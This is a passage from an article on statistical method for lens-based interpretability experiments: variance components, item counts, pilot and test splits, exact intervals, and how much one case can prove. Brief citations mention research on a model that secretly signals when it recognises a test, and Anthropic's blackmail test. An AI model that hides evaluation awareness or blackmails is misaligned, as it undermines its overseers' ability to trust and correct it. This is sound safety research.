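$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×model}}}{n_i n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n_i n_m n_s}.$$

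The item component measures how much the effect differs between items, and the model component how much it differs between models. The item-by-model component covers effects that occur only in certain combinations, such as a planet question that shows the effect on Gemma but not on Qwen. The residual is the variation between repeated runs of the same item on the same model. The seeds here control output sampling and are drawn afresh for each item.

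With invented components of 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, in that order, the standard errors are as follows.

| Items | Models | Seeds | Comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 1.09 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 160 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 160 | 0.29 |

The second and third rows both use 40 comparisons, but spreading them over items halves the standard error. Raising the number of items from 40 to 1,000 on a single model barely reduces it further.

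For a fixed number of comparisons, the best ratio of items to models is $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}/\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$, which is 4 here, so 160 comparisons would be split into about 25 items on six models. But adding a model takes more work than adding a prompt, since it requires downloading the model and fitting a lens, so it makes sense to use more items and fewer models than this.

Other kinds of seed don't fit the last term. A new training seed produces a new model closely related to the old one. The seed for fitting a readout affects every item on that model, so its contribution doesn't shrink as items are added. When a lens reads only the prompt's tokens, there is no sampling seed.

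### Why a few models limit the general claim

More items reduce every term in the formula except the model term. With unlimited items, the standard error is still $0.5/\sqrt{n_m}$, or 0.5 for one model and 0.25 for four. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 25 models.

The researcher also has to estimate the spread between models from the ones she tested. With four models, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, so even with unlimited items it would be ±0.80. With two models the multiplier is 12.7, and with one she can't estimate the spread.

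This limit disappears if she only wants to know about one particular model, because the model is then part of what she is studying. With 40 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/40} = 0.21$. She can make a fairly precise claim about that model from the same 40 results, but only a vague one about models in general.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, illustrate how much the choice of models can matter. They passed hidden states through the J-lens's averaged Jacobian and measured how stable a question's representation is when its wording, format, context or language changes. A score near 1 means the representation hardly moves compared with the distance between different questions. They tested four model sizes in each of four families.

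| Family | Sizes, in billions | Average stability, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.475, 0.516, 0.545, 0.480 |
| OLMo-2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | 0.431, 0.542, 0.606, 0.532 |
| Gemma-3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.585, 0.677, 0.650, 0.684 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 0.538, 0.617, 0.646, 0.666 |

Stability rises with every step in size among the Llama models but falls from the second-largest Qwen model to the largest. A researcher who tested only one of these groups could have used all 4,411 questions and estimated its trend very precisely, but that trend would not have held across models.

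Four model sizes from one family also provide less evidence than four unrelated models, for the same reason that fifty rollouts of one prompt provide less evidence than one rollout each of fifty prompts.

### How many items

The logarithm of the rank is a convenient outcome, because halving a rank then always counts as the same change, whether from 20 to 10 or from 200 to 100. In natural logarithms, that change is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Suppose that the difference in log rank between the two conditions has a standard deviation of 1.5 across items. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect,

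$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 1.5}{0.693}\right)^2 \approx 37.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises the number of items needed to 39. By the same formula, detecting a fourfold improvement in rank would take only about 10 items (12 with the correction), but detecting an improvement by a factor of 1.5 would take 108.

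This calculation assumes that both conditions use the same items. Suppose the log ranks have a standard deviation of 1.5 in each condition and a correlation of 0.5 between conditions, so the paired differences also have a standard deviation of 1.5. If each condition used different items, the researcher would need 74 items per condition, or 148 prompts in total instead of 74.

Recording only passes and failures would also raise the number of paired items she needs from 37 to nearly 80, even with the cutoff at the median rank. This is worse than the usual loss from a median split because the split also lowers the correlation between the conditions from 0.5 to 1/3, so pairing helps less.

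The standard deviation usually comes from a pilot. If ten pilot items give a standard deviation of 1.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7, and the required number of items anywhere from 18 to 123. With 20 pilot items, the required number ranges from 22 to 79. Planning for more items than the pilot's best estimate is wise.

Some quantities take far more items to estimate than an average difference does. Shi and colleagues also measured whether the pattern of distances among questions of one type stays the same under different wordings. With 20 questions of a type, 1.6% of their estimates met their criterion for reliability. With 100 questions, 85.9% did, and with 200, all of them did.

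### Keeping pilot items apart from test items

A pilot is also the right time to choose the cutoff, layers, positions and list of accepted target words. If the researcher then tests her claim on the same items, she will overestimate the effect, because she picked settings that happened to suit them.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) kept layer selection separate from testing. They looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates pleased messages from annoyed ones in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each language had 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose the layer for each model and the other fifteen to test it.

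To test reliability, they repeatedly divided the fifteen topics into two groups, computed a direction from each and measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same group, because shared topics would have inflated the agreement. For messages by native writers, the cosine at the last token ranged across models from 0.737 to 0.870 in English and from 0.101 to 0.399 in Yoruba. In the worst Yoruba case, a classifier at the same layer still got 62.5% of messages right. The pass rate can therefore be respectable even when another sample of topics would not reproduce the direction.

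The researchers then repeated the procedure for twenty different ways of dividing the 25 topics. English came first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 cases where all three languages had a result, but the individual numbers varied a lot. Averaged over all tokens, English agreement on one Gemma model was 0.473 in the main division, the lowest of the twenty, while the median was 0.717. Trying several divisions takes little extra work and can reveal an unlucky one like this, although, as Said and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't a replication on new data.

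Researchers can also avoid choosing layers on the test items by taking them from earlier work. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a Qwen model to put a special symbol in its answer when it recognised a test, and tried to predict the symbol from hidden states. They averaged their J-lens scores over layers 24 to 58, a range based on Anthropic's study, so the layers couldn't depend on the results. They chose the layers for their trained classifiers using separate labels from the original model.

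Fixing the layers doesn't remove every source of selection. The same researchers scored 22 J-lens readouts at 11 points in the text and highlighted the best readout at the best point, which had a median score of 0.717 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Because they picked the best result, a new sample would probably score somewhat lower. This doesn't weaken their conclusion that the method isn't yet reliable, since the selection favors the method. It would be a problem for a researcher who used 0.717 to argue that the method works.

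The list of accepted targets matters just as much when a concept has more than one token. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tracked the names of football and basketball clubs by the first tokens of their distinctive words, leaving out generic ones such as "FC". In a third to a half of replies, the token the model wrote wasn't on the list, often because the reply began with "FC" or bold formatting. Checking a few pilot replies would reveal such gaps before they affect the results.

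### Paired prompts, wordings and control words

Walters and colleagues wanted to know why models with web search sometimes give outdated answers when the right page is available. For each player who had changed clubs, they wrote two prompts that listed facts, including his old club, and asked for his current one. Only one of the prompts also included his up-to-date Wikipedia page. For each club, they subtracted the score without the page from the score with it. Anything peculiar to the player, such as the fame of his club, affects both scores and cancels out.

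For one player, Anthony Gordon, the page raised Qwen3-8B's logit-lens score for "Barcelona", his new club, by 15.59 points and lowered the score for "Newcastle United", his old club, by 5.96. Across all the transfers tested, the page also raised the new club's score when the model still gave the old answer, though by less. This held for three models and both lenses.

That last comparison, between players the model got right and players it got wrong, isn't paired, and one of the wrong-answer groups has only nine players. The researchers say they haven't tested the mechanism causally.

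When items share an instruction, its wording needs replication too. In the spider experiment, every item in condition A would begin with "Think carefully", so any oddity of that phrase affects all 40 items. Variation between wordings adds a term $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}/n_w$ to the variance, where $n_w$ is the number of wordings, and adding items doesn't reduce it. If $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$ is 0.25, using one wording raises the standard error for 40 items on four models from 0.30 to 0.58, and using four brings it down to 0.39. This component may well be large, as it was when Anthropic reworded its character-counting task.

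Using several wordings needn't require more runs. With four wordings of each instruction, ten items can use the first pair, ten the second, and so on.

Control words need no extra runs, because a single word list contains the rank of every token. For each item, the researcher can look up the target words of several other items, such as "Mars" and "Paris" for the spider question. If "Think carefully" improves their ranks as much as it improves the rank of "spider", its effect isn't specific to the unstated animal.

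A control can also show that a very reliable result is about something else. On one model, Said and colleagues found a layer where the Yoruba direction was highly reproducible, with an agreement of 0.943. But its overlap with a direction for sentence length was 0.997, so it had almost nothing to do with mood. Their rule against such layers excluded it, but that rule has its own cutoff. When they varied the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.25, the chosen layer or whether a result was available changed in 8 of 24 cases.

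### How much effort seeds deserve

Changing the seed sometimes makes very little difference. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to language models and tested whether methods could tell when an intervention worked only because of such a pathway. On the three larger models, they ran every configuration with three seeds, which changed the prompt split, the planted directions and the starting point of one method's training. For their main detector, the averages mostly moved by a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1, and no qualitative conclusion changed.

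The task mattered far more. For the hardest kind of pathway on GPT-2, the same detector scored 0.94 on subject-verb agreement and 0.54 on gendered pronouns. Ten more seeds on the agreement task would have given a stable but misleading estimate of how well the detector works on other tasks.

Still, the finding that seeds changed little is about averages over several configurations. When Liu and Chen reran a single GPT-2 configuration with the same seed on a different graphics card, some scores changed by up to 0.21, because small numerical differences led the optimisation to a different result. Changing the seed could affect a single configuration just as strongly. Liu and Chen also caution that their configurations aren't independent replicates because they share prompts, so the spread between them doesn't give a confidence interval.

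The texts used to fit the J-lens appear to matter little for some purposes. When Shi and colleagues fitted it on different collections of text, the rankings of items by stability correlated at 0.964 to 0.990. Replacing the J-lens with raw or compressed hidden states lowered the correlation to between 0.373 and 0.780, and averaging over the question's tokens instead of using the last one lowered it to between 0.161 and 0.561. So the readout and the position deserve more attention than the fitting texts. But even with a correlation of 0.99 over thousands of items, a single item near a cutoff can still flip, as the refitted lenses of He, Shen and colleagues showed. One refit is a sensible check when many items lie close to the cutoff.

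### Ranks, cutoffs and intervals

Walters and colleagues published median ranks as well as pass rates, and readers need both. These are their logit-lens results for the new club, just before the last layer.

| Model | Answer | Players | Median rank | In the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | new club | 62 | 1 | 69% |
| gemma-4-31b | old club | 9 | 69 | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20b | new club | 23 | 1 | 87% |
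| gpt-oss-20b | old club | 34 | 134 | 35% |
| qwen3-8b | new club | 40 | 1 | 83% |
| qwen3-8b | old club | 13 | 11 | 54% |

In the first row, the new club ranks first for at least half of the players but falls outside the top 15 for 31% of them. Either number alone would hide this split, which may be partly due to gaps in the token list. In the last row, the result depends on the cutoff. Seven of the 13 players pass at the top 15, but the median rank is 11, so at most six can pass at the top 10. The majority becomes a minority because the new club ranks just below tenth for one or more players. The 33% in the second row is three of nine players, with a 95% Wilson interval of 12% to 65%.

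One graph can show the results at every cutoff. For each condition, it plots the share of items at rank $K$ or better against $K$, with $K$ on a logarithmic scale from 1 to several thousand. If one condition's curve is above the other's everywhere, no cutoff would reverse the result. If the curves cross, the reader can see at which cutoff the result reverses.

For the main estimate, a mixed model puts the variance components directly into the analysis. It describes the difference in log rank for item $i$ in model $m$ as

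$$y_{im} = \mu + a_i + b_m + e_{im},$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $a_i$ and $b_m$ are the random deviations of that item and that model, and $e_{im}$ is everything else. Standard statistical software estimates $\mu$ together with the spread of each term. With only one result per item and model, it can't separate the item-by-model component from the residual, but the standard error of $\mu$ doesn't require that.

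An item-level bootstrap is simpler. It resamples the 40 items, as Méloux and colleagues resampled prompts for their circuits, keeps all the results for each drawn item together, and recomputes the average effect. This is repeated a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. Resampling individual runs instead would treat two wordings of one question as two questions. Shi and colleagues have about 17 queries per item, so resampling queries would make their intervals about four times too narrow if all the queries for an item gave the same result. They resample items, and when they train a predictor, they put all the queries for an item in either the training data or the test data.

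With few items, leaving one out at a time is a useful alternative. Said and colleagues computed their result 15 times, each time without one topic, and obtained the standard error from

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(T_{(-j)} - \bar T\right)^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of topics, $T_{(-j)}$ is the result without topic $j$, and $\bar T$ is the average of these results. If leaving out one topic changes the result far more than leaving out any other, readers should know which topic it is.

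Bootstrapping over four models makes little sense because only 35 different samples are possible. Reporting the estimate and interval for each model separately is more informative.

### A minimum design

A researcher with a small budget and a claim like the one about "Think carefully" could proceed as follows.

1. Write 60 items on varied topics and assign 20 of them at random to the pilot.
2. Choose four open models from at least two families, preferably models for which someone has already published a lens.
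3. Write four wordings of each instruction and rotate them over the items.
4. Use the pilot to choose the accepted target tokens, the position, the main cutoff and a band of layers for each model, and to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences.
5. Publish these choices, along with the control words and the main analysis, before running the other 40 items.
6. Run each test item once in each condition on each model, and save the hidden states.
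7. Report the average difference in log rank with an item-level interval for each model, the pass rates at several cutoffs, the same figures for the control words, and a file with every rank.
8. Refit the lens on different texts for one model and apply it to the saved hidden states.

The pilot takes 160 runs and the test takes 320, all on short prompts. If the standard deviation is 1.5, 40 items are just enough to detect a halving of rank on each model. If the pilot gives a larger estimate, the extra effort should go into more items.

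Someone who can't run four models should keep the 40 items, use one model and limit the claim to that model. This takes 80 test runs, a fifth of the number used in the first Llama injection test, which covered two concepts.

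## How much confidence a handful of runs allows

A researcher with a few results can still make a precise statement about them if she gives a range as well as a count. Suppose she draws five questions at random from a large collection, and the unstated intermediate ranks in the top 10 on all five. Her sample's pass rate is 100%, but the rate for the whole collection could be much lower.

### When every item passes

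If the true pass rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent items all pass is $p^n$. The exact 95% interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, starts at the rate $L$ that would produce such a clean sweep only 2.5% of the time:

$$L^n = 0.025, \quad \text{so} \quad L = 0.025^{1/n}$$

The table gives this lower limit and two common alternatives.

| Items, all passing | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand |
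|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 21% | 16% |
| 5 | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| 10 | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| 20 | 83% | 84% | 84% |

One pass in one trial rules out almost nothing, while 20 out of 20 is good evidence that the word usually passes.

The three methods give different results for a single item because their guarantees differ. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval does so only on average over the possible rates. For example, if the true rate is 20%, a single trial succeeds one time in five, and the Wilson interval after a success starts at 21%, which excludes the true rate.

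Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on 80,000 simulated test results with 3 to 100 questions each. They prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals to the exact one because it is usually wider than necessary. They mainly warn against the usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When every item passes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since resampling five passes can only produce five passes, but it is still reasonable for an interval around an average log rank over 40 items.

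### When no item passes

The same limits apply in reverse to failures. If none of 20 items passes, the two-sided upper limit is 100% − 83%, or 17%.

Doctors use a shortcut for this called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). For 20 items it gives 15%, which is lower than 17% mainly because the rule approximates a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% on one side. The exact one-sided limit is 13.9%. The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

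Eypasch and colleagues state the rule for samples of more than 30. It becomes useless for very small samples, such as two items, where it gives an upper limit of 150%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a similarly simple expression that also works for confidence levels other than 95%.

The upper limit on the success rate depends on what $n$ counts. For the 400 failed injections in Llama, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.75%. But those injections covered only two concepts, and if $n$ counts concepts, the exact two-sided limit is 84%.

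### Five pairs or six

For a comparison between two conditions, the simplest exact method is the sign test. The researcher asks each question under both instructions and notes which instruction gave the target word the larger margin. If the instructions make no difference, each item is equally likely to favour either one, so the chance that all $n$ items favour the same one is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

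When every question favours the same prompt, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 for five questions and 0.031 for six. Five questions can't reach the usual 5% level in this test, however large the differences are. The exact 95% confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. If all five questions favour "Think carefully", the share of all such questions that favour it could still be below half, as low as 48%. With six out of six, the lower limit is 54%.

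One contrary item raises the number of items needed from six to nine, and two raise it to twelve. The test also misses many real effects. If "Think carefully" helps on 80% of questions, all six items will favour it only 26% of the time.

Pass/fail verdicts make the problem worse, because an item with the same verdict in both conditions gives no evidence about which is better. Suppose six items pass under "Think carefully" and four of them also pass under "Answer at once". Only the two items with different verdicts are left for the test, and the p-value is 0.5.

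A t-test uses the sizes of the differences, but with few items it tends to exaggerate the effects it finds. Suppose that an instruction really halves the target's rank, and that the difference in log rank has a standard deviation of 1.5, both in general and in the sample. With five items, the average difference must exceed

$$2.776 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{5}} = 1.86$$

to be significant, which corresponds to a 6.4-fold improvement in rank. A researcher who found a significant effect would overstate it by a factor of more than three. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* makes this case against small studies in psychology. Most of the time they miss true effects, and when they detect one, it is because the effect happens to be considerably larger in the sample than in reality.

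### Random items and hand-picked items

All these figures assume that the researcher drew her items independently and at random from the population her claim is about.

Suppose a word makes the cutoff, or passes, on 30% of questions. Five randomly drawn questions would all pass only 0.2% of the time, so five out of five would be strong evidence against a rate that low. But a researcher who tries twenty questions will get at least five passes 76% of the time. If she prints only five of the passes, readers who use the table will conclude that the pass rate is at least 48%. If she instead reported all twenty results, and six were passes, the exact interval would be 12% to 54%, which includes the true rate.

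A researcher can select examples without meaning to. If she makes them up by hand, she will probably think of famous countries and familiar animals first, and the model may handle those unusually well. She can't correct for this with a formula unless she knows how her choice relates to the result. She can either draw items at random from a list that she didn't write for the purpose or limit her claim to the items she tested. If she kept only questions that the model answered correctly, the limits apply only to questions it answers correctly.

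The questions may also not be independent. Five questions about spiders that always pass or fail together give only as much information as one, so the lower limit is 2.5% instead of 48%. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with several questions about the same passage, even the standard correction for such groups gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping worked at every sample size.

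### How far a pass should change one's mind

An interval describes the pass rate, but a researcher usually wants to know whether the model represents the concept when it answers questions of this kind. Bayes's rule says how much a result should change the odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result if represented})}{P(\text{result if not represented})}$$

Suppose the target word passes on 60% of items if the model represents the concept and on 30% if it doesn't, perhaps because related words in the question raise the word's score. One pass then doubles the odds that the model represents the concept, so even odds become 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. Five independent passes double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or 97%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, so four passes and a failure give about 9 to 1.

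The 30% usually matters more than the 60%. If it were 3%, one pass would be 20-to-1 evidence. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, shows how much the meaning of a single positive result can depend on the false-positive rate. It considers a test that detects every case of a disease affecting one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, a person who tests positive certainly has the disease. If it gives one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, the probability is only 4.9%. If it also detects only 90% of cases, the probability falls just slightly further, to 4.5%. A test with this false-positive rate is hard to distinguish from one that never gives false positives, because it would still produce none among 13,000 healthy people 37% of the time.

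A safety auditor who sees "panic" or "fake" somewhere in a long transcript has a similar problem, because the behaviour she is looking for may be rare. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda asks for more data on how often the J-lens gives false positives. He considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and would treat a suspicious word at the start of an investigation as some evidence, but not conclusive.

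### A flaw that all the items share

Five passes count as 32-to-1 evidence only if nothing else could have made all five items pass. Suppose there is a small chance that the prompts share a flaw, such as a phrase that puts the target word in the top 10 whether or not the model represents the concept. Someone who started at even odds should then give these odds after a run of passes.

| Passes in a row | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a flaw | 5% chance of a flaw |
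|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 7.0 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

If there is a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every run pass, the odds favoring a higher pass rate peak after four straight passes and then fall. A word that passes 60% of the time would pass ten times in a row in only 0.6% of cases, so after ten straight passes a flaw is the more likely explanation.

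In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found this pattern in several hypothetical cases. In one, witnesses pick a suspect from a police line-up that has a 1% chance of being biased against him. If he was equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a Talmudic rule that freed a defendant if all the judges found him guilty.

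In the lens example, a failure can therefore be reassuring, because it rules out a flaw that would make every item pass. If that is the only kind of flaw possible, nine passes out of ten give odds of 293 to 1. One failure would not rule out a weaker flaw that makes items pass 90% of the time. If there is a 1% chance of such a flaw, nine passes out of ten give odds of only 11 to 1.

Control words, such as "ant" and "beetle" for the spider question, are a more practical way to look for a shared flaw.

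### What one clear case proves

Some claims need only one case. To show that a language model *can* do something, one model needs to do it only once. For example, Anthropic's change from soccer to rugby showed that replacing one concept with another can work. One clear counterexample also refutes a claim that something always happens.

A clear case refutes the global null, the hypothesis that no individual in the population shows the effect. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* calls the global null "quite a blunt tool". Rejecting it leaves open whether 1% or 100% of the population shows the effect.

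The defence fails near a cutoff because the case is no longer clear. "Spider" at rank 8 doesn't prove that the model can identify the animal, since words unrelated to the answer also reach rank 8 on some prompts. A counterexample at rank 12 is just as weak, because it refutes only the claim that the word is always in the top 10, which hardly anyone cares about for its own sake.

### Few subjects, many trials

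Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend studies with few participants by pointing to their record. Gustav Fechner and Hermann Ebbinghaus, two founders of experimental psychology, did much of their work on themselves, and their laws of perception and forgetting have held up for more than a century. Vision studies often test only two or three people, some of whom work in the laboratory. Yet Smith and Little see no sign in that field of the replication failures found in social and cognitive psychology, where about two thirds of the replication attempts in one large project failed.

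Smith and Little give three reasons for this. Vision researchers measure quantities such as contrast on well-defined scales, test precise mathematical models, and reduce random variation by using practised observers. Each observer completes many trials, so a paper with three observers contains three replications. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes the same approach in research on animals. Smith and Little accept that questions about how an effect varies across a population need larger samples, and that the famous successes are the ones people remember.

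This is a good argument for testing many items on one model, but not for testing a single prompt, which amounts to one trial with one participant.

Vision researchers often work close to a threshold on purpose. They vary the contrast of a pattern to find the level at which an observer detects it, say, half the time. Each response at that level is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the threshold can be very stable because it comes from a curve fitted to responses at many levels. A lens researcher could similarly make the hints in her questions gradually stronger, from "the small animal in the attic" to "the small animal that spins webs". Over many questions, she could then estimate how strong a hint has to be for half of the target words to make the top 10. A shift in this whole curve would be much better evidence that an instruction has an effect than a single word moving from rank 14 to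 rank 8.

### One patient and a group of controls

Neuropsychologists draw conclusions from even fewer subjects. They often study one patient with unusual brain damage and compare his score with those of a few healthy people. John Crawford and David Howell (1998), in *Comparing an Individual's Test Score Against Norms Derived from Small Samples*, recommended a modified t-test for this. If the patient scores $x$, and $n$ controls have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, then

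$$t = \frac{x - \bar x}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}},$$

with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. The square root allows for the uncertainty in the controls' mean, and the t distribution allows for the uncertainty in their spread.

The method works for a single prompt too. Suppose the margin of "spider" on ten questions about other animals has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. In condition A of the worked example, the margin was 0.15. That gives $t = 4.15/(1.5 \times 1.049) = 2.64$ and a p-value of 0.027. So although "spider" barely makes the cutoff, its margin on this question is unusually high compared with its margins on the other ten.

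But her claim was about the instructions, so she has to test the difference of 0.35 points between the two margins. For controls, she could ask the spider question after ten other pairs of phrases that shouldn't matter, such as "Here is a question" and "Please read this". If those differences average zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, $t$ is only 0.22. Her result is then ordinary, and the single-case method doesn't support her claim about the instructions, although it does support her other conclusion.

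A neuropsychologist who generalizes from one patient assumes that other people's brains are organized in much the same way. That assumption is harder to make about language models. Trott points out that even when models share a design and training data, we have no reason to expect the attention head at a given place in a layer to have the same function in each model.

### When the evidence is an intervention

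Nanda finds Anthropic's interventions on two-step questions more convincing than its word lists. A single successful intervention can be strong evidence. In one of his favourite examples, editing the hidden states changes whether Claude ends a line of verse with "the coming fight" or "the morning light". The edit affects the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

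Suppose that replacing "spider" with "ant" produces the answer "six" 60% of the time if the model uses the concept, and 1% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, one success then multiplies the odds that the model uses the concept by 60, nearly twice the factor from five passes with the word lists in the earlier example.

The 1% is plausible only if the model was far from answering "six" before the edit. If it gave "eight" a probability of 41% and "six" 39%, almost any disturbance could reverse the order, and the success would mean little. Anthropic required that the replacement not already be among Claude's ten most likely answers, which helps prevent this. Someone with a single item can also try random edits of the same size and compare how much each changes the probability of "six".

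Nanda is more cautious about interventions on long sampled answers, such as Anthropic's blackmail test. Removing a word's direction may simply make the model less likely to write that word, which affects the rest of the answer.

Even a large effect on one item doesn't show how common the effect is. Anthropic's method for replacing concepts worked on nearly all the questions about countries and on none of those about numbers.

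### Existence, prevalence and generality

An existence claim is that something happened at least once. A prevalence claim is about how often it happens on a certain kind of item in one model, and a generality claim is about how many models it holds for.

Even when every model in a small sample shows an effect, we can make only a weak claim about how general it is. If four out of four randomly chosen models show the effect, the exact lower confidence limit for the share of all models that have it is 40%. If the four come from two families and models in the same family always agree, there are only two independent observations, and the limit falls to 16%.

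Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, offer a method for small groups of people and suggest that it also works for neural networks. They test each participant separately, then estimate the share of the population that would show the effect, allowing for a 5% false-positive rate in each test. An effect in 4 of 5 participants, 6 of 10, 10 of 20 or 22 of 50 gives the same lower limit of about 25% for that share. The method doesn't work with only one participant.

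Trott finds no clear principles for what a representative sample of language models would be, whereas the population is reasonably clear in studies of people. So in his own examples of general claims, he writes that researchers identified something "across model instances" and then lists the models. Doing the same lets readers judge which other models are similar enough for a result to apply.

The table lists four amounts of evidence and the strongest claim each supports. The results are invented, and every row except the first assumes that the researcher drew the items at random.

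| Evidence | Strongest claim | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| One item | Existence, if the margin or the effect of an intervention is large; otherwise only a report of the result | "On this prompt, 'spider' ranked 8th after 'Think carefully' and 14th after 'Answer at once'. We don't know whether the instruction has this effect on other questions." |
| Several items on one model | A rough limit on prevalence in that model | "The unstated word made the top 10 on five of five questions. In this model, the rate for such questions could be anywhere from 48% to 100%." |
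| Many items on one model | A useful estimate of prevalence in that model | "The unstated word made the top 10 on 34 of 40 questions (95% interval 70% to 94%), and control words did so on 2 of 40. We tested only this model." |
| Many items on several models | Prevalence in each model tested, and a tentative claim about similar models | "'Think carefully' improved the average log rank in all four models, which we list with their intervals. We expect the effect in some similar models, but four models can't show how many." |
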